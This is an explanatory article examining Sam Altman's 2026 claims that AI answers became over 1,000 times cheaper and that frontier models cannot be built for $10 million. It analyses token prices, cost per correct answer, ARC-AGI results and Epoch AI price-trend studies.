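# Sam Altman's February 2026 claims on AI costs: answers 1,000 times cheaper, frontier models impossible for $10 million

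## What Altman said in New Delhi, and what he had said before

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. In February 2026 he visited New Delhi for the India AI Impact Summit, where he made two claims about the cost of artificial intelligence. The first was that the cost of getting an answer from an AI model had fallen more than 1,000-fold in 14 months and would fall further. The second was that nobody could build a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at the time, for $10 million.

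The claim about cheaper answers concerns what people pay to use a finished model, while the claim about frontier models concerns what a company pays to create one. Both can be true, just as air fares can fall while new airliners become more expensive to design.

Altman's claim that a frontier model can't be built for $10 million is better documented than his claim that answers have become 1,000 times cheaper. He took the $10 million position as early as June 2023 and has repeated it at least twice. The exact wording of the 1,000-fold claim in February remains unconfirmed, and the best text is a version he gave in Washington in March.

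### The vocabulary

In March 2026, at an infrastructure conference run by the investment firm BlackRock, Altman divided the work of AI into two phases, training and inference (Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*). In training, a huge number of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) process a mass of data for weeks or months to produce what is "really just a file of numbers". Inference is putting a question to that file and getting a response. He compared training to the 22 years a person spends growing up and getting an education, and inference to the second an educated adult needs for a physics problem.

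A developer pays for training before the model has any users, and that cost stays the same no matter how many people use the model. Inference adds a cost every time someone asks a question.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often only part of a word, and providers charge by the token. Altman told the BlackRock audience that OpenAI's business, and in his view every other model provider's, would come to look like selling tokens. Tokens from a bigger model can cost more. Reasoning also adds to the cost of an answer, because a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before answering and the customer pays for those steps too. Two answers of the same length can therefore differ greatly in cost. In the March version of his 1,000-fold claim, Altman started from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

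"Frontier" is a relative term. A model that was among the best in 2023 is no longer at the frontier, even though its weights have not changed. Altman distinguished between frontier and older models when the BlackRock interviewer asked him about competition with China. He said the United States was ahead on the most capable models, and China was ahead on the cheapest inference for a model two generations older.

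### Two days in February

Altman spoke in several settings in New Delhi, and press accounts do not always distinguish between them. On Thursday 19 February he gave a speech at the summit. Padmanabhan (2026), in *‘India well positioned to lead and shape AI’, says Sam Altman*, reported that the speech covered India's place in AI, the arrival of superintelligence and the case for spreading the technology widely. Altman did say that AI could make healthcare, education and physical goods much cheaper, but that is a claim about AI's effects, not its own price. IANS's *India’s AI opportunity is amazing* (2026) covers his remarks to reporters on the sidelines that day, which were about the growth of ChatGPT and of OpenAI's coding agent Codex in India.

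*India set to benefit as AI costs plunge* (Das, 2026), published in the newspaper Mint on 20 February, reported that, according to Altman, the cost of deploying and running AI applications was falling exponentially. Altman told a press roundtable he was optimistic that OpenAI would "drive prices down more than anyone thinks is possible or reasonable or likely". That matches the prediction in the first claim that the cost of an answer will fall further.

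On Friday 20 February, Altman gave an hour-long interview in the Indian Express newspaper's "Express Adda" series, where he made his remarks on the $10 million question. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) confirms the date and place. Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026), an unofficial summary of the whole interview, covers these remarks and his views on energy use per query but does not mention a 1,000-fold fall in cost.

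So the roundtable is the more likely setting for the 1,000-fold claim, but the evidence is weak. A summary of some forty questions will leave things out, and "an exponential pace" is not a number. No confirmed quotation supports either the "more than" or the 14 months, so both are best read as the reported gist of what Altman said. It is also unknown which model he had in mind at the end of those 14 months.

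### The version he gave in March

The BlackRock interview supplies most of the detail missing from the February reports. The interviewer asked Altman whether he was optimistic about meeting AI's demand for electricity. Altman replied that he was in the long term, but that demand was growing so fast that he was hoping for "a miracle" in how much work models could do per watt. As an example of past progress, he compared OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, which he said had come out 16 months earlier, with GPT-5.4, its latest at the time. He said that getting "the same answer to a hard problem" from the newer model cost about 1,000 times less. He immediately added, "Maybe I was a little bit wrong on the timeline", and said it might have been longer, but that the cost had fallen 1,000-fold since o1 in any case.

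This wording compares the cost of completing the same task with two models, so it does not mean that a typical customer's bill fell by the same factor. A customer who moves on to harder problems could easily spend more. Altman expected this, describing in the same interview models that would spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and someday billions, on a single valuable problem.

He named no problem, benchmark or dollar figure, so nobody outside OpenAI can redo the calculation. gentic.news later illustrated the claim with a problem that cost $100 on o1 in September 2024 and ten cents on GPT-5.4, but the site made up those amounts. It is also unclear whether he meant OpenAI's cost of producing an answer or the price customers pay. He was discussing electricity, which suggests OpenAI's cost, but at the New Delhi roundtable he had talked about prices.

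Altman said that people cite whatever amazing statistic they like about efficiency, and that he found this one incredible. A figure chosen that way is probably near the top of the range. He also had reason to pick a striking one, because he was addressing an infrastructure audience about two weeks after OpenAI's $110 billion funding round, and part of his message was that the company has to spend heavily on data centers well before the revenue arrives.

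His doubt about the timeline was reasonable. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full model on 5 December 2024. Fourteen months before the New Delhi visit was late December 2024, about two weeks after the full release. Sixteen months before the BlackRock summit was November 2024, between the two releases. At the time of the summit, the full model was about 15 months old and the preview about 18. The February and March figures therefore agree to within a few months, and both fit a comparison that starts at o1.

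A 1,000-fold drop means the cost halved about every six weeks if it took 14 months, or about every eight weeks if it took 18. The table converts Altman's statements to a twelve-month pace, assuming a steady decline. It includes his older rule of thumb, a tenfold fall each year, from an essay quoted in Willison (2025). It also includes a figure that Bret Taylor, the chairman of OpenAI's board, gave in Barcelona in the first week of March, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Chairman Said AI Model Costs Fell 100-Fold in 18 Months* (2026).

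| Date | Speaker | What became cheaper | Fall | Period | Pace over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Altman (Willison) | A given level of AI | 10-fold | 12 months | 10-fold |
| February 2026 | Altman (wording unconfirmed) | Getting an answer | More than 1,000-fold | 14 months | More than 370-fold |
| March 2026 | Taylor (Broadband Breakfast) | Running a state-of-the-art model | 100-fold | 18 months | About 22-fold |
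| March 2026 | Altman (Rev) | The same answer to a hard problem | About 1,000-fold | 16 months, by his count | About 180-fold |

The last figure rises to about 250-fold if the March comparison starts from the release of the full o1, and drops to 100-fold if it starts from the preview. Even the lower figure is ten times the pace of Altman's rule from a year earlier.

Taylor's figure is harder to reconcile with Altman's. The two men spoke for the same company in the same month about nearly the same period, yet their numbers differ by a factor of ten. They may not have been measuring the same thing. Taylor described the cost of running the best model at each date, adding that quality had improved by 50 percent, while Altman described the cost of reaching one particular answer. Both could be right if, say, running the model became 100 times cheaper and the newer model also needed only a tenth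 of the tokens to reach the answer. Neither gave enough detail to tell whether that is the explanation.

### The $10 million remark, 2023 to 2026

The second claim dates back to Altman's visit to India in June 2023. Outlook Business' *5 Major Shifts In AI Landscape Since Sam Altman's Last Visit* reports that he was asked whether a small team with $10 million could create a model like ChatGPT. He replied that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models". A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products build on. His answer drew a strong backlash in India.

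Phartiyal (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research*, reported from an Economic Times event in New Delhi on 7 June that Altman thought some nationally funded AI effort "feels like a good idea", particularly for improving government services such as health care. But he ruled out a small team matching OpenAI at its own work on a small budget.

The question and the answer were about different things, and much of the later argument comes from confusing them. "A model like ChatGPT" meant the ChatGPT of mid-2023, which gets easier to match as methods improve. To "compete with us", a team would have to keep up with OpenAI as its models improved too. If a low-budget team matched the 2023 ChatGPT in 2025 or 2026, that would answer the questioner but have no bearing on Altman's claim about competing with OpenAI.

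Altman was back in India on 5 February 2025, weeks after low-cost models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had made his 2023 answer look rash. According to Storyboard18, he said that people had taken the remark out of context, and that it was still expensive to stay at the frontier of pre-trained models, the product of the first and largest stage of training. But he said the industry had made great progress with distillation, training a smaller or cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Small reasoning models were now within reach of other teams, he said: "it's still expensive to train them, but it's doable".

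That was a real concession about small models, though he didn't say how much "doable" would cost. Distillation also needs a stronger model to learn from, which someone must already have paid for.

Altman had already expressed both parts of his 2026 position on that visit. He said the cost of the most advanced work would keep rising exponentially, and so would the returns. Metro Vaartha's *OpenAI CEO calls India potential AI leader* also quotes him as saying that "the cost for a given unit of intelligence" seemed to fall about tenfold in a year. Press quotations from these events need some care. Storyboard18 quotes Altman as saying he does not think cheaper models mean the world will need less AI hardware, while Metro Vaartha omitted the negative, which reverses the meaning. Only Storyboard18's version fits his next remark, that people would use AI for many more things as the cost came down.

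A year later, on the day of the summit speech, Padmanabhan called Altman's praise for India a notable shift from the "hopeless" remark. Altman's tone had changed more than his position. When the $10 million comment came up at the Express Adda the following day, he said it had been about frontier models, not AI development in general, and that frontier models had only become more expensive since. (Stellar Moments dates the comment to the previous year, but the original exchange was in 2023.) He called India's narrower, specialized models "incredible". He also said that an Indian company with enough funding could certainly build at the frontier, so he sees the obstacle as money, not location.

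Altman has not softened his position on frontier models since 2023. But in 2025 he said a smaller budget could buy small reasoning models, and in 2026 he added specialized models.

The claim also gives little information about what a frontier model costs. The questioner picked the $10 million figure, and Altman said only that it was too low, which is consistent with a cost of $11 million or $10 billion. He did not estimate the actual cost in any of these exchanges, or say whether it should include staff, data and failed experiments as well as the computation that produces the finished model.

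## What "the cost of an answer" means

When Altman says an answer has become 1,000 times cheaper, he could mean the list price, the cost per answer, the cost per correct answer or the serving cost. These fall at different rates, and one can rise while another falls.

The list price is a provider's published charge per million tokens. It has one rate for input, meaning the question and any material the user sends with it, and usually a higher rate for output, which includes a reasoning model's intermediate steps. A single model can have several list prices. OpenAI's developer documentation lists separate rates for batch jobs, long prompts and cached input, which is text the model has recently processed and can reuse.

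The cost per answer is what a user pays for one response:

cost per answer = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

The cost of an answer can depend far more on the number of tokens than on the price of each one. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a visual puzzle that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons at greater length, used 138,000 on the same puzzle. At the same list price per token, its reasoning would have cost more than 1,400 times as much.

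Models often get hard problems wrong, and users pay for the wrong answers too. The cost per correct answer takes that into account:

cost per correct answer = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

R is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and N is the expected number of attempts needed to get a correct answer. The user always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − R it fails and the user has to start again, so N = 1 + (1 − R)N, which gives N = 1/R. If an attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds one time in five, a correct answer takes five attempts on average and costs 50 cents.

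This only works if the attempts are independent and the user can recognize a wrong answer. But a model that misreads a question will often misread it again, and someone who asks for legal advice may not find out that the advice was wrong until much later.

The serving cost is what the provider spends on chips, electricity and everything else needed to produce the answer. It is easy to work out for a small model. *BDH-CQ* (2026) presents a puzzle-solving model that takes about 0.85 seconds per puzzle on an Nvidia H200 chip. At $3 an hour for the chip, each puzzle costs $0.0007. The paper calls the model 57 times cheaper than a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that costs four cents a puzzle and scores somewhat higher. But this compares the hardware cost of one model with the selling price of the other, which may include a profit margin.

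OpenAI does not publish the chip time behind its answers, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for its models. Prices are an unreliable guide to its costs. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (31 July 2026), finance chief Sarah Friar wrote that the company had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80 percent the day before. The same essay credits recent software work with reducing serving costs by 20 percent. Other savings may have contributed to the Luna cut, but OpenAI's costs are unlikely to have fallen fivefold overnight, as the price did.

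Prices for open-weight models, which any company can download and run, give a better idea of serving costs, because competition stops sellers from charging much more than the hardware costs them. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) use them this way in *The Price of Progress*. They found a sudden price drop among models with middling scores on a science test, which open-weight models did not share, and they suspect that competition rather than better technology caused it.

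### Cost-of-pass

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the cost per correct answer. A model's "cost-of-pass" on a problem is the expected cost of one attempt divided by the probability that the attempt succeeds. If the model can never solve the problem, its cost-of-pass is infinite. The "frontier cost-of-pass" is the lowest cost-of-pass of any available model, or a human expert's fee if that is lower.

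Under the formula, a correct answer gets cheaper if the price per token falls, the model uses fewer tokens, or it succeeds more often. Erol and colleagues ran ten models eight times each on up to 128 problems from each of six datasets, and their results can be used to separate these three effects for two OpenAI models.

On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, OpenAI's o1 got 72.5 percent of its attempts right at 52 cents per attempt. o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model released eight weeks later, got 77.1 percent right at about 2 cents. Dividing cost by success rate gives 72 cents per correct answer for o1 and 2.6 cents for o3-mini, which is about 28 times less. Because the 2 cents is rounded, the true ratio could be up to a third higher or about a fifth lower. The list price fell about 14-fold, from $60 to $4.40 per million output tokens, so o3-mini must also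 have used about half as many tokens. Its higher score reduced the cost per correct answer by only about 6 percent.

These averages don't show the problems that a model never solves. Erol and colleagues also calculated the cost problem by problem, using a human expert at $20 wherever that was cheaper than relying on the model. On that measure, a correct AIME answer cost $2.85 with o1 and $2.03 with o3-mini. Most of the $2.03 must be the expert's fee, since o3-mini's own attempts cost so little. In the same experiment, then, the cost fell 28-fold for someone who only needs the problems the models can solve, but 1.4-fold for someone who needs all of them.

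The paper that introduced the framework also shows a weakness in it. When a small model guessed at random on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the formula put the cost of each correct answer at about $0.0002. The best model that wasn't guessing, with the expert as backup, cost about $8 per correct answer. Random guessing gets roughly a quarter of four-option questions right, but those correct answers are worthless to a user who can't tell them from the wrong ones.

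One popular way to deal with undetected errors is majority voting, which means asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer. Erol and colleagues found that three or four votes saved no money on any of the six datasets, though they tested this only on models without special reasoning training. Voting may raise the score, but not by enough to justify the cost of the extra attempts.

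### From o1 to GPT-5.4

OpenAI's *o1* documentation lists prices of $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. The *GPT-5.4* page lists $2.50 and $15, so input became six times cheaper and output four times cheaper. The price of cached input fell the most, from $7.50 to $0.25, or 30-fold, which matters mostly for long sessions that send the same material repeatedly.

A hard problem typically involves a short question and a lot of reasoning, so output tokens account for most of the cost, and the overall price fall is close to fourfold. A 1,000-fold fall in cost needs another factor of about 250, which could come from fewer tokens, fewer failed attempts, a cheaper model in the same family, or a serving cost that fell faster than the price.

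The table shows how the first three could add up for a 1,000-token question. It uses real prices, including the $0.75 and $4.50 listed for OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 mini*, but the token counts and success rates are invented.

| Scenario | Output tokens | Chance of success | Cost per correct answer | Fall since o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 20,000 | 25% | $4.86 | – |
| GPT-5.4, nothing else changed | 20,000 | 25% | $1.21 | 4-fold |
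| GPT-5.4, a tenth of the tokens | 2,000 | 25% | $0.13 | 37-fold |
| GPT-5.4, also right every time | 2,000 | 100% | $0.033 | 150-fold |
| GPT-5.4 mini, right every time | 2,000 | 100% | $0.0098 | 500-fold |
| GPT-5.4 mini, fewer tokens still | 900 | 100% | $0.0048 | 1,000-fold |

To reach 1,000, the last row needs 22 times fewer tokens than o1, a perfect success rate and a switch to the mini model. That switch may not count, because Altman compared o1 with GPT-5.4 itself, according to Rev's transcript.

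The full GPT-5.4 can reach a 1,000-fold reduction more easily on a harder problem. If o1 solved the problem only one time in 30, its cost per correct answer would be about $36, and a GPT-5.4 that solved it every time with 2,000 tokens would be more than 1,100 times cheaper. On a problem that o1 already solved reliably, the same tenfold saving in tokens would make GPT-5.4 only 37 times cheaper. Altman's number may be so large because he specified a hard problem.

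Serving costs could also close the gap. Suppose, again with invented figures, that OpenAI spent $48 to generate a million o1 output tokens that it sold for $60, and spends $3 to generate a million GPT-5.4 tokens that it sells for $15. Its cost per token would have fallen 16-fold while the price fell fourfold, and the table's 150-fold drop would become 600-fold. Altman's talk of electricity suggests that he meant serving costs, as does his credit to engineers who had made the low-level chip code and the data centers more efficient. OpenAI gets those savings first, and customers benefit only if it lowers its prices.

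Several smaller improvements can combine to cut costs by a large factor. *Tycho* (2026) tested software that lets language models play ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. A run with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost about one percent as much as a run with Anthropic's Opus 5, with nearly the same number of moves. The paper attributes the saving to a cheaper model, a cache that supplied about 90 percent of the input tokens, and fewer calls to the model per move. This compares two companies' models, so it doesn't measure progress over time, but it shows that the cost of a run can differ 100-fold without a 100-fold difference in list price.

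### A puzzle that cost thousands of dollars

The most dramatic public example of falling costs comes from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of colored-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The solver gets two tries, and only an exact match counts. The puzzles need no specialist knowledge. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the average online worker solved 77 percent of the public evaluation set.

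In December 2024, OpenAI invited the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, to test o3-preview, an early version of the reasoning model that followed o1. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the model scored 76 percent at a low-compute setting and 88 percent when the foundation lifted the limits on compute.

In a thread archived by Thread Reader, the philosopher Toby Ord calculated that at the high setting the model made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and wrote about 137 pages per attempt, or about 43 million words per puzzle.

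Nobody knows exactly what this cost, because OpenAI never sold o3-preview and it had no list price. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think*, reported that the foundation first estimated about $3,000 per puzzle for the high setting and later raised this to about $30,000. Ord's figure of 43 million words is about 57 million tokens, by the rule of thumb that a token is three-quarters of a word. That many tokens would cost around $3,400 at o1's output price, or around $34,000 at the price of o1-pro, a version of o1 that uses more compute. OpenAI's *o1-pro* page lists that price as $600 per million output tokens. So the tenfold revision mostly reflects a different guess about which price to apply.

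The low setting has the same problem. The high setting used 172 times as much compute, which suggests that the low one made about six attempts per puzzle, if the attempts were of similar length. Dividing Vahdati and colleagues' figure of $4,500 per puzzle for the high setting by 172 gives about $26 for the low one. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* gives around $200, based on o1-pro's price.

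A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 percent at $11.64 per puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues calculate that the cost fell 390-fold from $4,500, but say the drop "largely reflects reduced test-time parallelism", meaning fewer attempts run side by side.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the fall in cost came from making fewer attempts. Making six attempts instead of 1,024 in December 2024 would have cut the bill from $4,500 to $26, a factor of about 172, without any technical progress. By this estimate, everything else accounts for the remaining fall from $26 to $11.64, a factor of a little more than 2.

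But the newer model is a real improvement. With six attempts, the 2024 model scored 76 percent, while GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 percent. If GPT-5.2 Pro needed fewer attempts, it was because each one was more likely to be right. The 390-fold saving would also have been real for a customer who needed a score of 88 percent and was willing to pay $4,500 per puzzle, though there can't have been many such customers.

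Repeated attempts explain much less of the drop in cost at a lower score. Aigazine's *GPT-5.1 delivers 300× cost reduction over o3-preview with 72.8% benchmark score* compares o3-preview's low setting, which scored 75.7 percent at $200, with GPT-5.1, which scored 72.8 percent at 67 cents. Altman responded that he had "consistently underestimated" how fast the price of intelligence falls, and called a 300-fold improvement in one year "nuts". If the starting cost is $26 instead, the improvement is 39-fold. Going from about six attempts to one would account for at most a factor of six, so cheaper tokens, shorter reasoning or both account for at least another factor of six.

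Training on the benchmark makes these comparisons less reliable. OpenAI told ARC Prize that o3-preview's training had included 75 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, with less compute available and no direct training on the puzzles. It scored only 41 percent at low effort and 53 percent at medium. Since then, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, AI companies have been tuning their systems to this kind of puzzle. Costs have probably fallen faster on ARC-AGI-1 than on problems that companies haven't tuned their systems for.

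### Why the starting point matters

New abilities tend to be very expensive at first, because the people demonstrating them want to show that something can be done at all. ARC Prize, for example, described o3-preview as using "near-max resources". A fall in cost measured from such a demonstration will be much larger than one measured from a system in use at the time.

ARC-AGI-1 has enough results to show the size of the effect. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists several independent systems built on commercial models. One, which Eric Pang created in 2025, scored 77.1 percent for an estimated $2.56 per puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues report that by February 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 93 percent for $1.88.

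| Starting system | Starting cost per puzzle | Later system | Later cost per puzzle | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, high (88%) | $30,000 | GPT-5.2 Pro (90.5%) | $11.64 | 2,600-fold |
| o3-preview, high (88%) | $4,500 | Opus 4.6 (93%) | $1.88 | 2,400-fold |
| o3-preview, high (88%) | $4,500 | GPT-5.2 Pro (90.5%) | $11.64 | 390-fold |
| o3-preview, low (76%) | $200 | GPT-5.1 (72.8%) | $0.67 | 300-fold |
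| o3-preview, low (76%) | $26 | GPT-5.1 (72.8%) | $0.67 | 39-fold |
| Pang's system (77.1%) | $2.56 | Opus 4.6 (93%) | $1.88 | 1.4-fold |

The second row happens to match the New Delhi claim closely, with the cost falling more than 1,000-fold in the 14 months from December 2024 to February 2026. But it starts with a system that nobody could buy, making 1,024 attempts per puzzle, and ends with a competitor's model. The last row is unfair to the claim, because it covers a much shorter period and ignores a gain of 16 points.

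Higher scores cost more, even at a single date. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro solved 31 percent of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at 81 cents per puzzle attempted. With software from the company Poetiq that made the model check and revise its work, it solved 54 percent at $31 per attempt. The cost per correct answer rose from $2.61 to $57, and each additional puzzle solved cost about $130. When a later model reaches 54 percent without that software, part of the measured fall in cost will come from no longer needing this extra spending.

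Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger sample. Among the highest-scoring models on GPQA-Diamond, the cost of a given level of performance fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold among the lowest-scoring.

The choice of starting model also affects the measured fall in list prices. The output price fell 40-fold from o1-pro, rather than o1, to GPT-5.4, so a 1,000-fold fall in cost would require only a further 25-fold reduction. The Decoder reports that o4-mini, released in April 2025, scored 21 percent on ARC-AGI-1 at about five cents per puzzle, while o1-pro needed about $11 for a comparable score. This roughly 220-fold difference arises largely because o1-pro was such an expensive way to get that result.

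Altman's baseline, o1, is a fairer choice than o3-preview or o1-pro because customers paid its list price. But it was still the expensive first version of a new kind of product.

### Friar's case for counting outcomes

In July 2026 Friar argued that customers should stop judging AI by the price of tokens. Her essay of 17 July, OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), proposes dividing the full cost of the work by the number of tasks that met the required standard. For a business, the full cost includes employees' time, human review, retries and rework. Two weeks later, in the essay on the Luna price cut, she wrote, "Customers do not buy tokens for their own sake."

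OpenAI's CFO argues that a model with cheaper tokens can cost more overall, because it may need several attempts and a person to fix its mistakes, while a more expensive model gets the job done the first time. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s CFO*, covered the argument for Fortune under the line "Forget cost per token."

The argument is correct but incomplete, and it is convenient for a company that sells expensive models. Erol and colleagues had arrived at nearly the same measure 15 months earlier. They too noted that a full accounting should include the cost of checking answers and of failures, but they left those costs out of their main results. Friar's comparisons also omit them. For example, she writes that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a software engineering test by 72.7 percent to 69.9 at an estimated 36 percent lower cost, but that cost covers only use of the model, not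 human review.

Retries alone can be a large expense that list prices don't show. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a puzzle-solving system that called GPT-5.2 through OpenAI's servers. In the developers' own test, only 2,216 of 14,106 calls succeeded, because of rate limits, timeouts and server errors. That run cost $19.69 per puzzle. The official run cost $38.99 per puzzle, probably because even more money went on failed calls, according to the paper.

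Better software around a model can lower the cost of an outcome even if the model and its price stay the same. Friar reports that improving how GPT-5.6 Sol retained its reasoning and managed long sessions raised its score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent with a sixth of the output tokens. If the score is treated as a success rate, output tokens per success fell about 17-fold.

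Including human work makes the fall much smaller. If someone has to check every attempt, the formula becomes:

cost per correct answer = (cost per attempt + cost of checking) ÷ chance of success

In the o1 and GPT-5.4 table, the cost per correct answer falls 1,000-fold from the first row to the last. If a reviewer paid $40 an hour spends three minutes on each attempt, checking adds $2 per attempt. The total cost of a correct answer then falls only about sixfold, from $12.86 to just over $2, mostly because the success rate is higher. In the last row, the model accounts for half a cent of that total and the reviewer for nearly all the rest, so even free tokens would barely change the customer's total cost.

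## How fast prices have fallen, and whether 1,000-fold fits

Most studies of AI prices leave out the reviewer's wages and track only what a customer has to pay to use a model that reaches a fixed score on a benchmark. Because the score is fixed, the cost per question and the cost per correct answer fall by the same factor, so it doesn't matter which one a study reports.

### Measuring a price at a fixed performance level

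One way to measure how fast prices have fallen is to choose a benchmark score, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and fit a rate of decline to those prices. Adamczewski (2025) did this with six benchmarks in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, written for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI.

One of the chosen levels was 33 percent on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. GPT-4 scored 33 percent when OpenAI released it in March 2023. The table shows the cheapest model at that level over the next 21 months, according to Epoch AI's data. Each price blends the input and output rates.

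| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

Epoch estimated the rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the prices, which assumes that the price falls by the same percentage every month. The fitted price falls from $53 to 8 cents, or 40-fold per year. The first and last actual prices give a slower rate, about 26-fold per year. Neither rate describes any particular year well, because the price fell from $6 to 13 cents in under three months and then barely moved until December.

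Across the performance levels Epoch examined, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year. The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell about 9-fold per year. The price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond fell fastest, but that rate comes from four models released within seven months. In that time the price fell from $7.50 to 12 cents, or about 60-fold, and the 900-fold figure assumes the same pace for a full year.

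Adamczewski warned that the fastest declines were all recent and might not last. The largest fall over any 14 months in Epoch's data was about 290-fold, from $37.50 for GPT-4 to 13 cents for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

These are prices per token, so they don't reflect changes in the number of tokens a model uses. Epoch checked this and found that the cost of running whole evaluations had fallen at a similar rate, according to a note quoted on the blog Simian Words. That was easier to assume in early 2025, when most of the models in the data did not write out long reasoning before answering.

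The fitted rate can also depend heavily on the statistical method. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve*, a LessWrong forum post, estimated how quickly costs fell on Aider Polyglot, a programming benchmark. Ordinary regression, which treats all the scatter in the data as scatter in cost, gave a halving time of 2.43 months. Treating all of it as scatter in the dates gave 1.03 months, and a compromise between the two gave 1.41. The same data therefore gave annual falls of about 31-fold, 3,200-fold and 365-fold, depending on the method. The middle estimate happens to match the pace of Altman's claim almost exactly, but the post cautions that the Aider data cover a short period and leave out many small, cheap models.

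### Epoch's 2026 study

In September 2026, Epoch published a larger study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), which counts the full cost of running a model on a question, including its reasoning tokens. It found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had fallen by about 47 percent per quarter since 2023, which compounds to about 13-fold per year.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each date, it uses the cheapest way to reach a given score, which can mean choosing a different model, reasoning setting or token limit.

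*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports separate rates for different kinds of task. Costs fell by 39 to 43 percent per quarter on game puzzles, or 7- to 10-fold per year, and by 50 to 52 percent per quarter on mathematics, or 16- to 19-fold per year.

The rate of decline depended more on how long ago a model first reached a performance level than on the subject. When a model first reaches a level, the cost of that performance falls by 66 percent per quarter, or 75-fold per year. Two years later, it falls by 32 percent per quarter, or 4.7-fold per year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium while it is the only one selling a new ability, and that competition and better technology then bring the price down.

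Something similar happened with reasoning models at the start of 2025. Du (2026) notes in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the Chinese company DeepSeek priced its R1 reasoning model at $0.55 per million input tokens when o1 cost $15. Within weeks of o1's full release, a customer who found R1 good enough could pay 27 times less per input token.

The 75-fold annual rate doesn't last a year, so it overstates the fall a customer would see. If the quarterly decline slows evenly from 66 to 32 percent over two years, the cost falls about 60-fold in the first 14 months. At a constant 75-fold per year, it would fall 154-fold in that time.

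Costs fell unevenly on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that they changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. An earlier essay, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, put the fall for one FrontierMath score at about threefold from April to December 2025, a period within the 14 months that Altman's February claim covers.

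Roodman and Bye consider their numbers "reasonably representative of reality" but not exact. The detailed data begin in 2023, but Epoch has coarser evidence that prices had been falling at the same rate since November 2021, when OpenAI made GPT-3 generally available.

### From 30 cents to a twenty-fifth of a cent

Epoch's best-known example comes close to Altman's 1,000-fold figure. Roodman and Bye write that OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released on 31 January 2025, could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, 725 times less.

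The date is right for o3-mini, the smaller model, but wrong for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Two other datasets support this. Zhu's price records first include o3-mini in February 2025, and in Du's data, the price of reasoning models doesn't rise to o3's $10 per million input tokens until the second quarter of that year.

But 30 cents per question is surprisingly high for o3-mini. At its output price of $4.40 per million tokens, that pays for about 68,000 tokens. In Erol and colleagues' experiment, o3-mini cost about 2 cents per AIME mathematics problem, one-fifteenth as much. Epoch may have run o3-mini at a much higher reasoning setting, or may have attached o3-mini's release date to the cost of the full o3. The release date makes o3-mini the more likely starting model, but the high cost leaves some doubt.

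The end price almost certainly reflects OpenAI's 80 percent cut to Luna's price. Luna cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens when OpenAI announced it on 26 June 2026, according to Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026). OpenAI cut those prices to $0.20 and $1.20, as it announced on 30 July in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026).

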